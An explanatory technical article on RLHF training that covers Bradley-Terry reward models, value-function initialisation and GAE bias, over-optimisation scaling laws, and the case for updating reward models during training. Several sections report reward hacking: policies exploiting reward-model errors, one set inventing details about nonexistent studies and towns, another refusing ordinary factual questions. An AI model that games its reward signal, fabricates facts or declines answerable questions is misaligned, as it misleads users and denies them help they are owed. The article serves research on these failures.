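# Training a preference reward model together with the policy it scores: drift, over-optimisation and the case for keeping the critic fixed

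## What are the policy, the reward model and the critic, and which of them changes in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model toward qualities that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a rule, such as a good summary or a helpful tone. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they will pick, and the language model is then trained to raise that network's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

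Usually, training changes the language model and leaves the scoring network fixed. Several recent methods update both in the same run, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the field as moving that way. People use the word "critic" for two networks that do different jobs, so it is hard to judge whether updating both is wise without first knowing which network is which.

### From human comparisons to a score

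Two OpenAI papers set the pattern. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covered summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to instructions in general and introduced the InstructGPT models.

For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons). To make the reward model, the team took the fine-tuned model, removed the layer that turns its internal state into next-word probabilities, and trained it to output a single number instead. Finally, another copy of the fine-tuned model, called the policy, generated answers to about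 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy to score higher.

The last stage used no human labels, so in that stage the policy could learn about human preferences only through the reward model, which captured them imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups and found that a reward model predicted the choices of the labellers whose data it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, about 73%.

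The training loss for the reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out in the form now standard. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x. The predicted chance that a person prefers output a to output b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

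and if the labeller did choose a, the loss on that comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ).

Suppose one summary scores 2 and another scores 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the first. If the labeller picks the first, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pulls the two scores closer together.

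Now add 100 to both scores. The difference is still 1, the prediction is still 73%, and the loss has not moved. The same holds for any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

[ r(x, a) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, b) + c(x) ] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, states the consequence: "Only differences of rewards are supervised." If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better. A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is good, because labellers comparing two bad answers still pick one. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with the undetermined constant by shifting all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. This fixes one constant for the whole model but leaves the offsets of individual prompts undetermined.

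When a reward model is updated, its scores on a prompt can all rise by three points with no change in which outputs it favours. The average score is therefore not evidence for or against reward drift (a change in the reward model's judgements, caused by its own updates, that takes it away from human judgement). Detecting drift requires comparing scores for different outputs to the same prompt.

### What the policy maximises

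The policy does not simply chase the score. Its objective is

expected r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy (a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning), and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). An output that the policy has made about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference adds one nat to that average, and β is the price of a nat in units of reward.

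Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that a fixed reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those it was trained on.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal policy for this objective assigns each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, which normalisation removes, so the free constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With β = 0.05, the default in Hugging Face's open-source *PPO Trainer*, an output that scores one point above another has its relative odds multiplied by e^20, or roughly 485 million. Training runs of ordinary length do not get that far, but the penalty still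 leaves the policy a lot of room to change. Whether those changes are improvements depends almost entirely on whether the one-point difference reflects something people care about. Lambert notes that many newer reasoning pipelines switch the penalty off entirely.

### Four networks, two of them frozen

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, list the networks that a standard PPO run holds in memory.

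| Network | What it starts as | What it does | During policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The supervised model | Produces the outputs | Trained |
| Reference policy | The same supervised model | Shows how far the policy has moved | Frozen |
| Reward model | A network already fitted to human comparisons | Scores a finished output | Frozen |
| Value function | A copy of the reward model | Predicts, from an unfinished output, the reward to come | Trained |

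The value function is needed because the reward model gives its score only at the end. A forty-word summary gets one number, which doesn't show which words contributed to it. The value function predicts the final reward at each point in the summary, so PPO can compare the reward it got with what it could have expected. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function separate weights from the policy, so that its early updates would not damage the policy, and initialised it from the reward model. Two of the four networks, the value function and the reward model, can therefore be identical at the first training step, but training changes the value function from then on and leaves the reward model fixed.

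Many current training runs have no value function. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the most popular alternative, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several outputs per prompt and compares each with the group. This saves a network about as large as the policy. The literature calls GRPO "critic-free" because it has no value function, but it can still use a reward model, and the policy can still exploit that model. The developers of the Beam model used GRPO with a reward model as the main source of reward, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that their first recipe collapsed when the policy exploited the reward model.

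### One prompt through one training step

Take a Reddit post about a dispute with a landlord, and suppose the policy summarises it as "Landlord kept deposit", followed by a marker that ends the text. That makes four tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. The reward model gives the finished summary 1.5. With β = 0.05, and with invented values for everything else, the step looks like this:

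| Token | Log-ratio, policy to reference | Reward at this token | Total reward from here on | Value function's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.4 | −0.02 | 1.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| kept | 1.0 | −0.05 | 1.42 | 1.00 | +0.42 |
| deposit | −0.2 | +0.01 | 1.47 | 1.60 | −0.13 |
| end marker | 0.8 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.20 | +0.26 |

The second column compares the policy with the reference policy. Multiplying it by −β gives the penalty at each token, and the reward model's score of 1.5 comes at the end marker. The fourth column is the return, the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Each of the value function's predictions uses only the tokens before the one in that row. Real logs show the same pattern. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) includes a completion whose rewards are small penalties followed by a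 score of 4.50 at the end.

The last column, the advantage, drives the policy update. "Landlord" turned out better than predicted, so PPO makes it more likely in that position. After "Landlord kept" the prediction had been 1.60, and the rest of the summary did not live up to it, so "deposit" becomes slightly less likely. PPO also caps the step. If "Landlord" had a probability of 0.30, PPO gives no further credit for raising it past 0.36. (Actual implementations blend these differences with shorter-range estimates, which changes the numbers and not the idea.)

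The value function gets its update from the same table. Its prediction of 0.90 moves toward 1.40, and its prediction of 1.60 moves toward 1.47. The reference policy and the reward model don't change. If the same summary comes up again a thousand steps later, the policy will give it a different probability and the value function will make a different prediction, but the reward model will still output 1.5.

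### Two things that "updating the critic" can mean

"Updating the critic" may mean only the adjustment just described, refitting the value function to observed returns. This is routine, because a value function predicts how well the current policy will do and so goes out of date whenever the policy changes. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) treats its continuous retraining as part of PPO. The training run also provides the correct value to fit. In the example, the prediction was 0.90 and the return was 1.40, so the next update shrinks the gap. The value function also doesn't set the policy's goal. Lambert gives the standard result that subtracting any baseline that depends only on the text so far leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. A bad baseline mostly makes learning noisier, though the blended estimates also introduce some bias.

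People dispute whether the reward model should change too. Suppose an update raised its score for the landlord summary from 1.5 to 2.5 while the scores of rival summaries stayed the same. Training would then push the policy harder toward that summary, and the value function would learn to predict the higher score. No measurement in the run would show whether the change was a mistake, because the reward model is meant to match human judgement, and policy training doesn't collect any new human judgements.

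The main reason to update the reward model during training is distribution shift. As the policy trains, its outputs come to differ from those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model fitted to early outputs can mislead the policy later, even if it had unlimited data of the early kind.

Retraining the reward model between runs is an old practice. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on all the labels so far. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same loop, although in practice most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama among the systems built with repeated rounds of such training. In joint training,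 the policy and the reward model both update within one run, in alternating or simultaneous steps. Whether retraining happens between runs or within one, the policy generates the outputs that the reward model trains on next. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this coupling as a game between the two.

### Where the new signal comes from

Methods that update the reward model differ in their losses, schedules and architecture. For studying drift, it is more useful to sort them by the new information each update adds to the reward model.

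Some reward model updates use fresh preference labels. The algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) repeatedly collects new choices between the current policy's outputs, updates the reward model to fit them, and then trains the policy on the updated model's scores. A simulator made the choices in those experiments, so they test the mechanism of fresh labelling but not how real labellers would behave over a long run.

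Other updates rely on verified answers or reference examples. When a maths problem has a known solution, a rollout (one complete attempt by the policy) either reaches it or does not. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) uses such right-or-wrong outcomes to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest attempts, so that it does not become outdated. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the policy answers questions about long documents. The reward model grades the evidence that the policy extracts, and it is trained further only on attempts that pass a check against the outcome. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy writes critiques, and the network that scores them is trained again on a set-aside dataset before every policy step. In each case, information from outside the loop can reveal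 the reward model's errors, though it may cover only part of what people want, as when a correct final answer gives no information about tone.

Some updates to the reward model use no new labels. R2M, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), ends every training step by updating the reward model on the batch the policy has just produced, with the policy's internal activations as an extra input. Its algorithm has no step that collects labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* likewise improves the reward model on groups of the policy's own samples, then feeds the improved scores back to the policy.

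Most of the disagreement about joint training is about this difference. A fresh label or a checked answer can show that the reward model misjudged an output, which an update computed from the model's own scores cannot do. Such an update may still help if the model's original judgement was sound but extended badly to unfamiliar outputs, because the update can spread the sound judgement to them. But if the reward model has started to favour, say, confident padding, the update will spread that preference too. The training curves will look healthy in both cases.

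## What happens to a value function that starts as a copy of the reward model?

Many later projects followed Stiennon and colleagues in starting the value function as a copy of the reward model. The copy already reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number on roughly the right scale. Huang and colleagues add that this warm start can improve the first gradients the policy receives and help it keep more of its general ability during training.

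From the first training step, though, the copy has a new target. Write s_t for a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the first t tokens of the answer. Training fits the value function to

V^π(s_t) = expected value of [ r(x, y) − β · (sum of the log-ratios of the tokens still to come) ],

where the expectation runs over all the ways the current policy π might finish the answer. The KL penalties are part of the target.

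Suppose an early policy completes the prefix "Landlord kept" well 40% of the time, scoring 2, and otherwise scores 0. Ignoring penalties, the correct value of the prefix is 0.8. If training raises the success rate to 90%, the correct value rises to 1.8, even though human judgements of the summaries and the reward model's scores for them haven't changed. So the value function moves away from human judgement by design. It does harm only when its estimate of the policy's return is wrong, and how much harm depends on how the policy update uses that estimate.

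### From values to advantages

The advantage, which drives the policy update, compares a token with what the policy usually does at that point:

A^π(s_t, a_t) = Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V^π(s_t),

where Q^π is the expected return after choosing token a_t. The exact advantage is unknown, so PPO estimates it with a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the one-step error

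δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is positive when the token left the answer in a better position than the value function had predicted. The number γ discounts later rewards, and RLHF usually sets it to 1. GAE then adds up the errors from this token onward, with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The estimate uses only the next prediction when λ = 0 and everything up to the end of the answer when λ = 1.

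### With λ = 1, errors add noise and no bias

Set γ = λ = 1 and write out the sum. Each V(s_{t+1}) that one term adds, the next term subtracts, and what remains is

Â_t = ( r_t + r_{t+1} + … ) − V(s_t).

The value function now appears only once, as a baseline subtracted from the real return, and it depends only on text that came before token t. Lambert's result about such baselines then follows in one line. The value function's contribution to the average policy gradient at a prefix s is, up to sign,

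Σ_a π(a|s) · V(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = V(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The middle step uses π∇log π = ∇π, and the last uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1 however the policy changes. The result holds even if V is inaccurate. If V is five points too low, every sampled token looks five points better than it should, which adds an upward push to its probability. These extra pushes cancel when averaged over all the tokens the policy might have sampled.

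A real run averages over a finite batch, so they cancel only approximately. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measure the problem with explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var( return − V ) / Var( return ).

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a constant. Below 0, subtracting the value function makes the advantages noisier than subtracting a plain average would. When Pan and colleagues trained a small language model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. During those steps, gradients were large and the success rate was low and unstable. To check that the value function was the cause, they took one that had already converged on another game, FrozenLake, and added random noise to its outputs. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew, and it collapsed when the noise had a standard deviation of 10, against typical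 values of about 0.5, even though the gradient was still right on average.

### With λ below 1, errors change the direction of training

Write the value function as the correct value plus an error, V = V^π + e. Putting this into the GAE formula with γ = 1 shows how the error enters the advantage estimate:

−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) · [ e(s_{t+1}) + λ e(s_{t+2}) + λ² e(s_{t+3}) + … ].

The first term is the baseline again and cancels on average, but the bracket doesn't, because it contains errors at prefixes that include token t. A token that leads to overrated prefixes therefore gets too much credit, and more samples won't correct this. The bracket drops out if λ = 1 or if the value function is accurate. This agrees with Schulman and colleagues, who state that λ < 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

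Consider a policy that always writes three tokens: "Deposit", then "kept" or "withheld" with equal probability, then the end marker. Both summaries score 1 and the penalties are zero, so the correct value is 1 at every prefix and every true advantage is 0. Suppose the value function instead gives −4 for the prompt alone, −2 after "Deposit", −1 after "Deposit kept" and −3 after "Deposit withheld".

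| Token | True advantage | Estimate, λ = 1 | Estimate, λ = 0.95 | Estimate, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deposit" (then "kept") | 0 | 5 | 4.76 | 2 |
| "kept" | 0 | 3 | 2.90 | 1 |
| End marker after "kept" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Deposit" (then "withheld") | 0 | 5 | 4.66 | 2 |
| "withheld" | 0 | 3 | 2.80 | −1 |
| End marker after "withheld" | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every estimate is wrong, but with λ = 1, "kept" and "withheld" both get 3, so training favors neither on average. With λ = 0.95, "kept" gets 0.1 more, and the policy slowly shifts toward it even though the reward model scores the two summaries the same. The gap is 1 − λ times the difference between the two errors, which is 2, so it is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 here and would be 2 with λ = 0.

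### Why the copied predictions start out wrong

Reward-model training applies the loss only to the score at the end marker. The network also outputs a score at every earlier token, but those scores are never trained against a label. For a summary that begins "Been with GF for", Huang and colleagues report scores of −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth and 0.65 at the end marker. In every reward model and policy they examined, almost all the scores before the end marker were negative.

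This is harmless in a reward model, because RLHF uses only the last number. Once the network becomes the value function, the earlier numbers serve as predictions of the final return. A prediction of −4.87 for a summary that ends up at 0.65 is more than five points too low, because nobody trained the network to make it.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied the effects of this initialisation on long mathematical reasoning. Their policy was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a rule-based checker gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With standard PPO, accuracy fell as soon as training started and the answers became much shorter. Nothing in the checker's rule obviously favoured short answers, so the team looked at the advantages. The copied value function gave low values to early prefixes and higher values to later ones,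 which made most one-step errors positive. GAE sums these errors, so the earliest tokens received the largest advantages.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to this link between position and advantage, but the bias formula suggests a more direct reason. Suppose the value function outputs −4 at every prefix and λ = 0.95. If the policy stops now with a wrong answer, the end marker's advantage is −1 − (−4) = 3. If it writes another 1,000 tokens and gets the answer right, the final jump is 1 − (−4) = 5, but GAE multiplies this by 0.95^1000, which is practically zero, when it computes the current token's advantage. The update therefore favours stopping early. With λ = 1, the current token would get the full 5, and the update would favour the longer answer. With forty tokens to go, λ = 0.95 keeps about 13% of the jump, which may be why copying the reward model caused less trouble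 in summarisation.

This experiment is also useful for the wider question about updating critics because its reward came from a rule-based checker and could not drift. The collapse must therefore have come from the policy update.

### Value pretraining

To fix this, Yuan and colleagues propose training the value function before the policy. They hold the policy fixed, sample answers from it, and fit the value function to the full return until its loss and explained variance settle. Reinforcement learning then starts with this trained value function. During the pretraining, the loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They attribute the fast drop to the predictions moving into the right range, and the slow one to the value function learning which tokens help.

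The policy and the value function also use different values of λ. If the value function's training target uses λ < 1, the target includes the value function's own later predictions, and the real reward's contribution shrinks by a factor of λ for each token back from the end of the answer. Setting λ = 1 for the value function removes both problems. The policy's advantages still use λ = 0.95.

On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, standard PPO got 5.6% right with an 8,000-token limit. Value pretraining alone raised this to 29.4%, and both changes together raised it to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares the 8,000-token baseline with a 16,000-token run. In a comparison after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the score rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with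 150, a drop the team attributes to possible overfitting.

Yuan and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. The V(s_t) that GAE subtracts adds none, but with λ < 1 the estimate also contains values at later prefixes, and errors in those values do bias it. Their method probably works because training the value function on full returns makes those later values more accurate.

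Setting λ below 1 causes bias but reduces noise. In the AIME experiments, λ = 1 for the policy gave 29.4% and λ = 0.99 gave 41.9%, so the reduction in noise outweighed the bias. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found the opposite in ordinary RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against a learned reward model with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward got worse with each reduction. They explain that a pretrained language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so the gradients are not very noisy to begin with. Long reasoning probably has more noise to remove, and a pretrained value function introduces less bias when λ drops below 1. The two sets of experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more.

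### Does the starting point matter once training is under way?

Two older experiments compared a value function copied from the reward model with one copied from the supervised model, and they disagree.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that the two starting points led to similar results on a 7-billion-parameter model, differing only in stability early in training. They call the reward model a "less-than-perfect choice" because a value function has to judge every step. Pretraining the value function made training more stable, and they recommend it in general. Their final recipe still initialises the value function from the reward model, then pretrains it.

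"InternLM2 Technical Report" (2024) reports that a value function copied from the reward model had higher loss for the first few iterations than one initialised differently. After about 20 iterations its loss was consistently lower, and the policy trained with it earned higher rewards. The report suggests that the early loss shows how different the two tasks are, and that the later advantage comes from what the reward model had already learned about judging answers. The team copied the reward model without its final scoring layer, so the value function inherited its internal features but not its prefix scores. They also pretrained the value function for 50 iterations with the policy frozen.

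Neither result is conclusive. Zheng and colleagues ran their comparisons on a subset of their data and often stopped before training had reached its best result. InternLM2's higher reward is the reward model's own score, so it could reflect better answers or just faster optimisation of the same imperfect target. Both teams found that the copied network needs time to learn its new task, and both trained it for a while before training the policy.

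### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In recent work on reasoning and agents, the reward often comes from a program that checks the result, so there may be no reward model to copy. The value function then commonly starts from a language model with a new output layer. Pretraining the value function is still standard, and *Start Classifying* (2026) lists it among the usual refinements to PPO for reasoning. *Le Critique* (2026) used only 20 pretraining steps to keep its comparison simple, and notes that several earlier projects gained from much longer pretraining.

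In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to operate a computer terminal, with a value function of the same size and γ = λ = 1. In an earlier run without warm-up, the value function's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. In the later run, after a warm-up on a separate set of tasks, it never went below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so warm-up may not account for the whole difference.

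The largest models in this group are those of Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, who trained policies of up to 397 billion parameters. They point out a weakness in pretraining on a single policy: the initial policy rarely produces long, correct answers, so the value function sees few of them. They pool answers from policies of different strengths instead. During reinforcement learning, the value function learns from full returns at five times the policy's learning rate, and takes two passes over each batch where the policy takes one. For the policy's advantages, λ depends on the answer's length T:

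λ = 1 − 1 / (1.5 T).

The final reward keeps about half its weight at the first token with this rule, however long the answer is. The method averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks with a 397-billion-parameter model, compared with 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO.

Warm-up also protects the shared weights when the policy and the value function have most of their weights in common. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to decide when to use a search tool, gradients from an untrained value function damage these weights, and policy training then has to undo the damage. Skipping the warm-up lowered the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, by about nine points. This damage doesn't pass through the advantage estimate, so setting λ = 1 would not prevent it.

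A pretrained value function still needs updates during policy training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a value function that writes out its reasoning before giving a number. It trains this network on observed returns and then alternates between updating it and updating the policy. (A few methods, including DVPO and RFPO, freeze the value function as well.)

### What a wrong value function can damage while the reward model stays frozen

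A poor value function can slow training, push the policy toward worse outputs, and, if it shares weights with the policy, degrade the policy directly. Some of this damage can last. For example, once the policy has stopped writing long answers, it may not resume even if the value function becomes very accurate about short ones.

The value function cannot change how the frozen reward model scores the policy. So if the value function misdirects training badly enough, the score falls, as the AIME accuracy did.

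For the same reason, improving the value function can't correct the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates padded summaries by one point. As the policy learns to pad, an accurate value function learns to predict the extra point, and its less noisy advantages may help the policy exploit the mistake faster. Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of this limit in trials with a 27-billion-parameter model. When they raised the value function's learning rate, its explained variance first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. They then turned to the tasks and the reward, which gave no credit for partial progress.

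## How does a fixed reward model fail as the policy improves?

A reward model's score for an output is the true reward plus some error. Policy training can raise the score by improving the outputs or by shifting toward outputs with large positive errors. Early in training, the score rises mostly because the outputs improve, since the policy still writes the kind of text that labellers compared. But training also makes rare outputs common. Labellers compared few of those, so the reward model had little training data to correct its scores for them.

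*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The reference policy produces A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because it mixes true quality with a spurious feature that C has a lot of. On random pairs of different outputs from the reference policy, the reward model scores the better one higher 92% of the time, since nearly all such pairs are A against B.

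The formula for the optimal policy, π_ref · exp( r / β ), gives the effect of weakening the KL penalty:

| Penalty β | Share of C | Average score | Average true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

At first the policy mostly swaps B for A, and true quality improves. Once B has almost disappeared, the policy can raise its score further only by swapping A for C. In the last row, the score is 0.009 points higher than in the row above, but quality is 0.229 points lower, which leaves the policy worse than before training.

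This failure is called over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets high scores on new prompts too, so scoring its responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model won't reveal the problem.

Some errors in a reward model are harmless, such as a constant added to every score. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues, the damage depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that optimisation can produce more of. During optimisation, true reward may rise and then fall, improve throughout, or decline from the start.

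### The over-optimisation scaling laws

Measuring the effect requires knowing the true reward throughout training, and paying people to judge every checkpoint is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of those labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The gold model then scored the results.

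They optimised in two ways. One was PPO with the KL penalty set to zero. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but the chosen answers follow a different distribution from the policy's own, at a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the initial gold score to zero, the team found that these curves fitted the gold scores:

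best-of-n: R(d) = d ( α − β d )

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d ( α − β log d )

The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain is 0.75 at d = 1 and peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL of 4 nats. It drops back to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4, a KL of 16 nats. Reaching the peak takes about n = 148 answers per prompt, while losing the whole gain takes about 24 million. With these constants, best-of-n could overshoot the peak but would hardly ever end up worse than the starting policy.

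Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n can, because each update starts from the policy the last one left. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. KL increases so differently under the two methods that Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare them.

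The team proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. The proxy's own score kept climbing, but no simple formula fitted it well.

Why should the gold score fall, and not just level off? Suppose the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing an output with one more point of score would then bring

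Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) )

points of true reward on average. With equal variances that is half a point. The score would exaggerate the improvement, but more optimisation would never make things worse. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They link this kind of failure to β. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α served for every proxy size while β shrank as the proxies grew, which suggests that larger reward models mainly hold up better far from their data.

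The larger of two policies that Gao and colleagues compared, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, did not seem to exploit the proxy faster, though a more capable policy might be expected to. It started higher and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are limited evidence, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down for systems able to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Their design also measures only how far a proxy departs from the labels, so it misses any error from labels that don't reflect what people want.

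### Later tests of the laws

The reinforcement learning formula also describes methods with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied policies trained directly on human comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. So the rise and fall appears with or without a separate reward model, but the logarithm may not be essential.

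Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain grows like

√( min( log M, K ) ).

M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so the data can at most identify the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M outputs is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Once K is around log M, the data provide no basis for moving the policy further, and doing so risks optimising for the reward model's errors.

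They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. They selected among samples from a fixed policy rather than training it. If the formula is right, preference data has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. However, the theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their quality, so it doesn't cover labels collected on an improved policy's outputs.

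With a KL penalty, the gold score may level off without falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps and found that the gold score levelled off and 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. A proxy based on Qwen and another based on Llama predicted held-out preferences equally well, at about 80%. But when probed with factual questions, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of probes, while policies trained against the Llama proxy stopped answering. One Llama policy answered 35% of ordinary factual questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards, when it typically explained how to look the answer up. A reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of its errors a policy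 will exploit, and a flat average gold score can hide the resulting failures.

A better reward model may not solve this. Generative reward models, which write out reasoning before they score, do better on validation tests than versions that answer directly. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

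### Why researchers started updating the reward model

Updating the reward model during training is older than the use of reward models in language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The reward model learned from new comparisons while the agent trained. The team removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, and in one test they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training.

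The agent trained with a fixed reward model did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The early comparisons came from an untrained agent, which probably lost many points and won few, so the reward model would have learned much more about losing than about winning. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue during reinforcement learning.

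*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that makes it less likely that the reward model in that test was just undertrained. The researchers froze the final reward model from their most successful run on each of nine games and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the frozen model had already learned from thousands of comparisons, which should have made training easier, the new agent never did significantly better than an agent trained alongside its reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward shot up while the game score collapsed.

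The frozen reward model had learned from clips of one agent's progress through the game. The new agent took a different route and found behaviour those clips didn't cover. Agents trained online also sometimes exploited their reward models, but only temporarily. Ibarz and colleagues explain that an annotator can mark down an exploit once it becomes common, and the next update removes the incentive.

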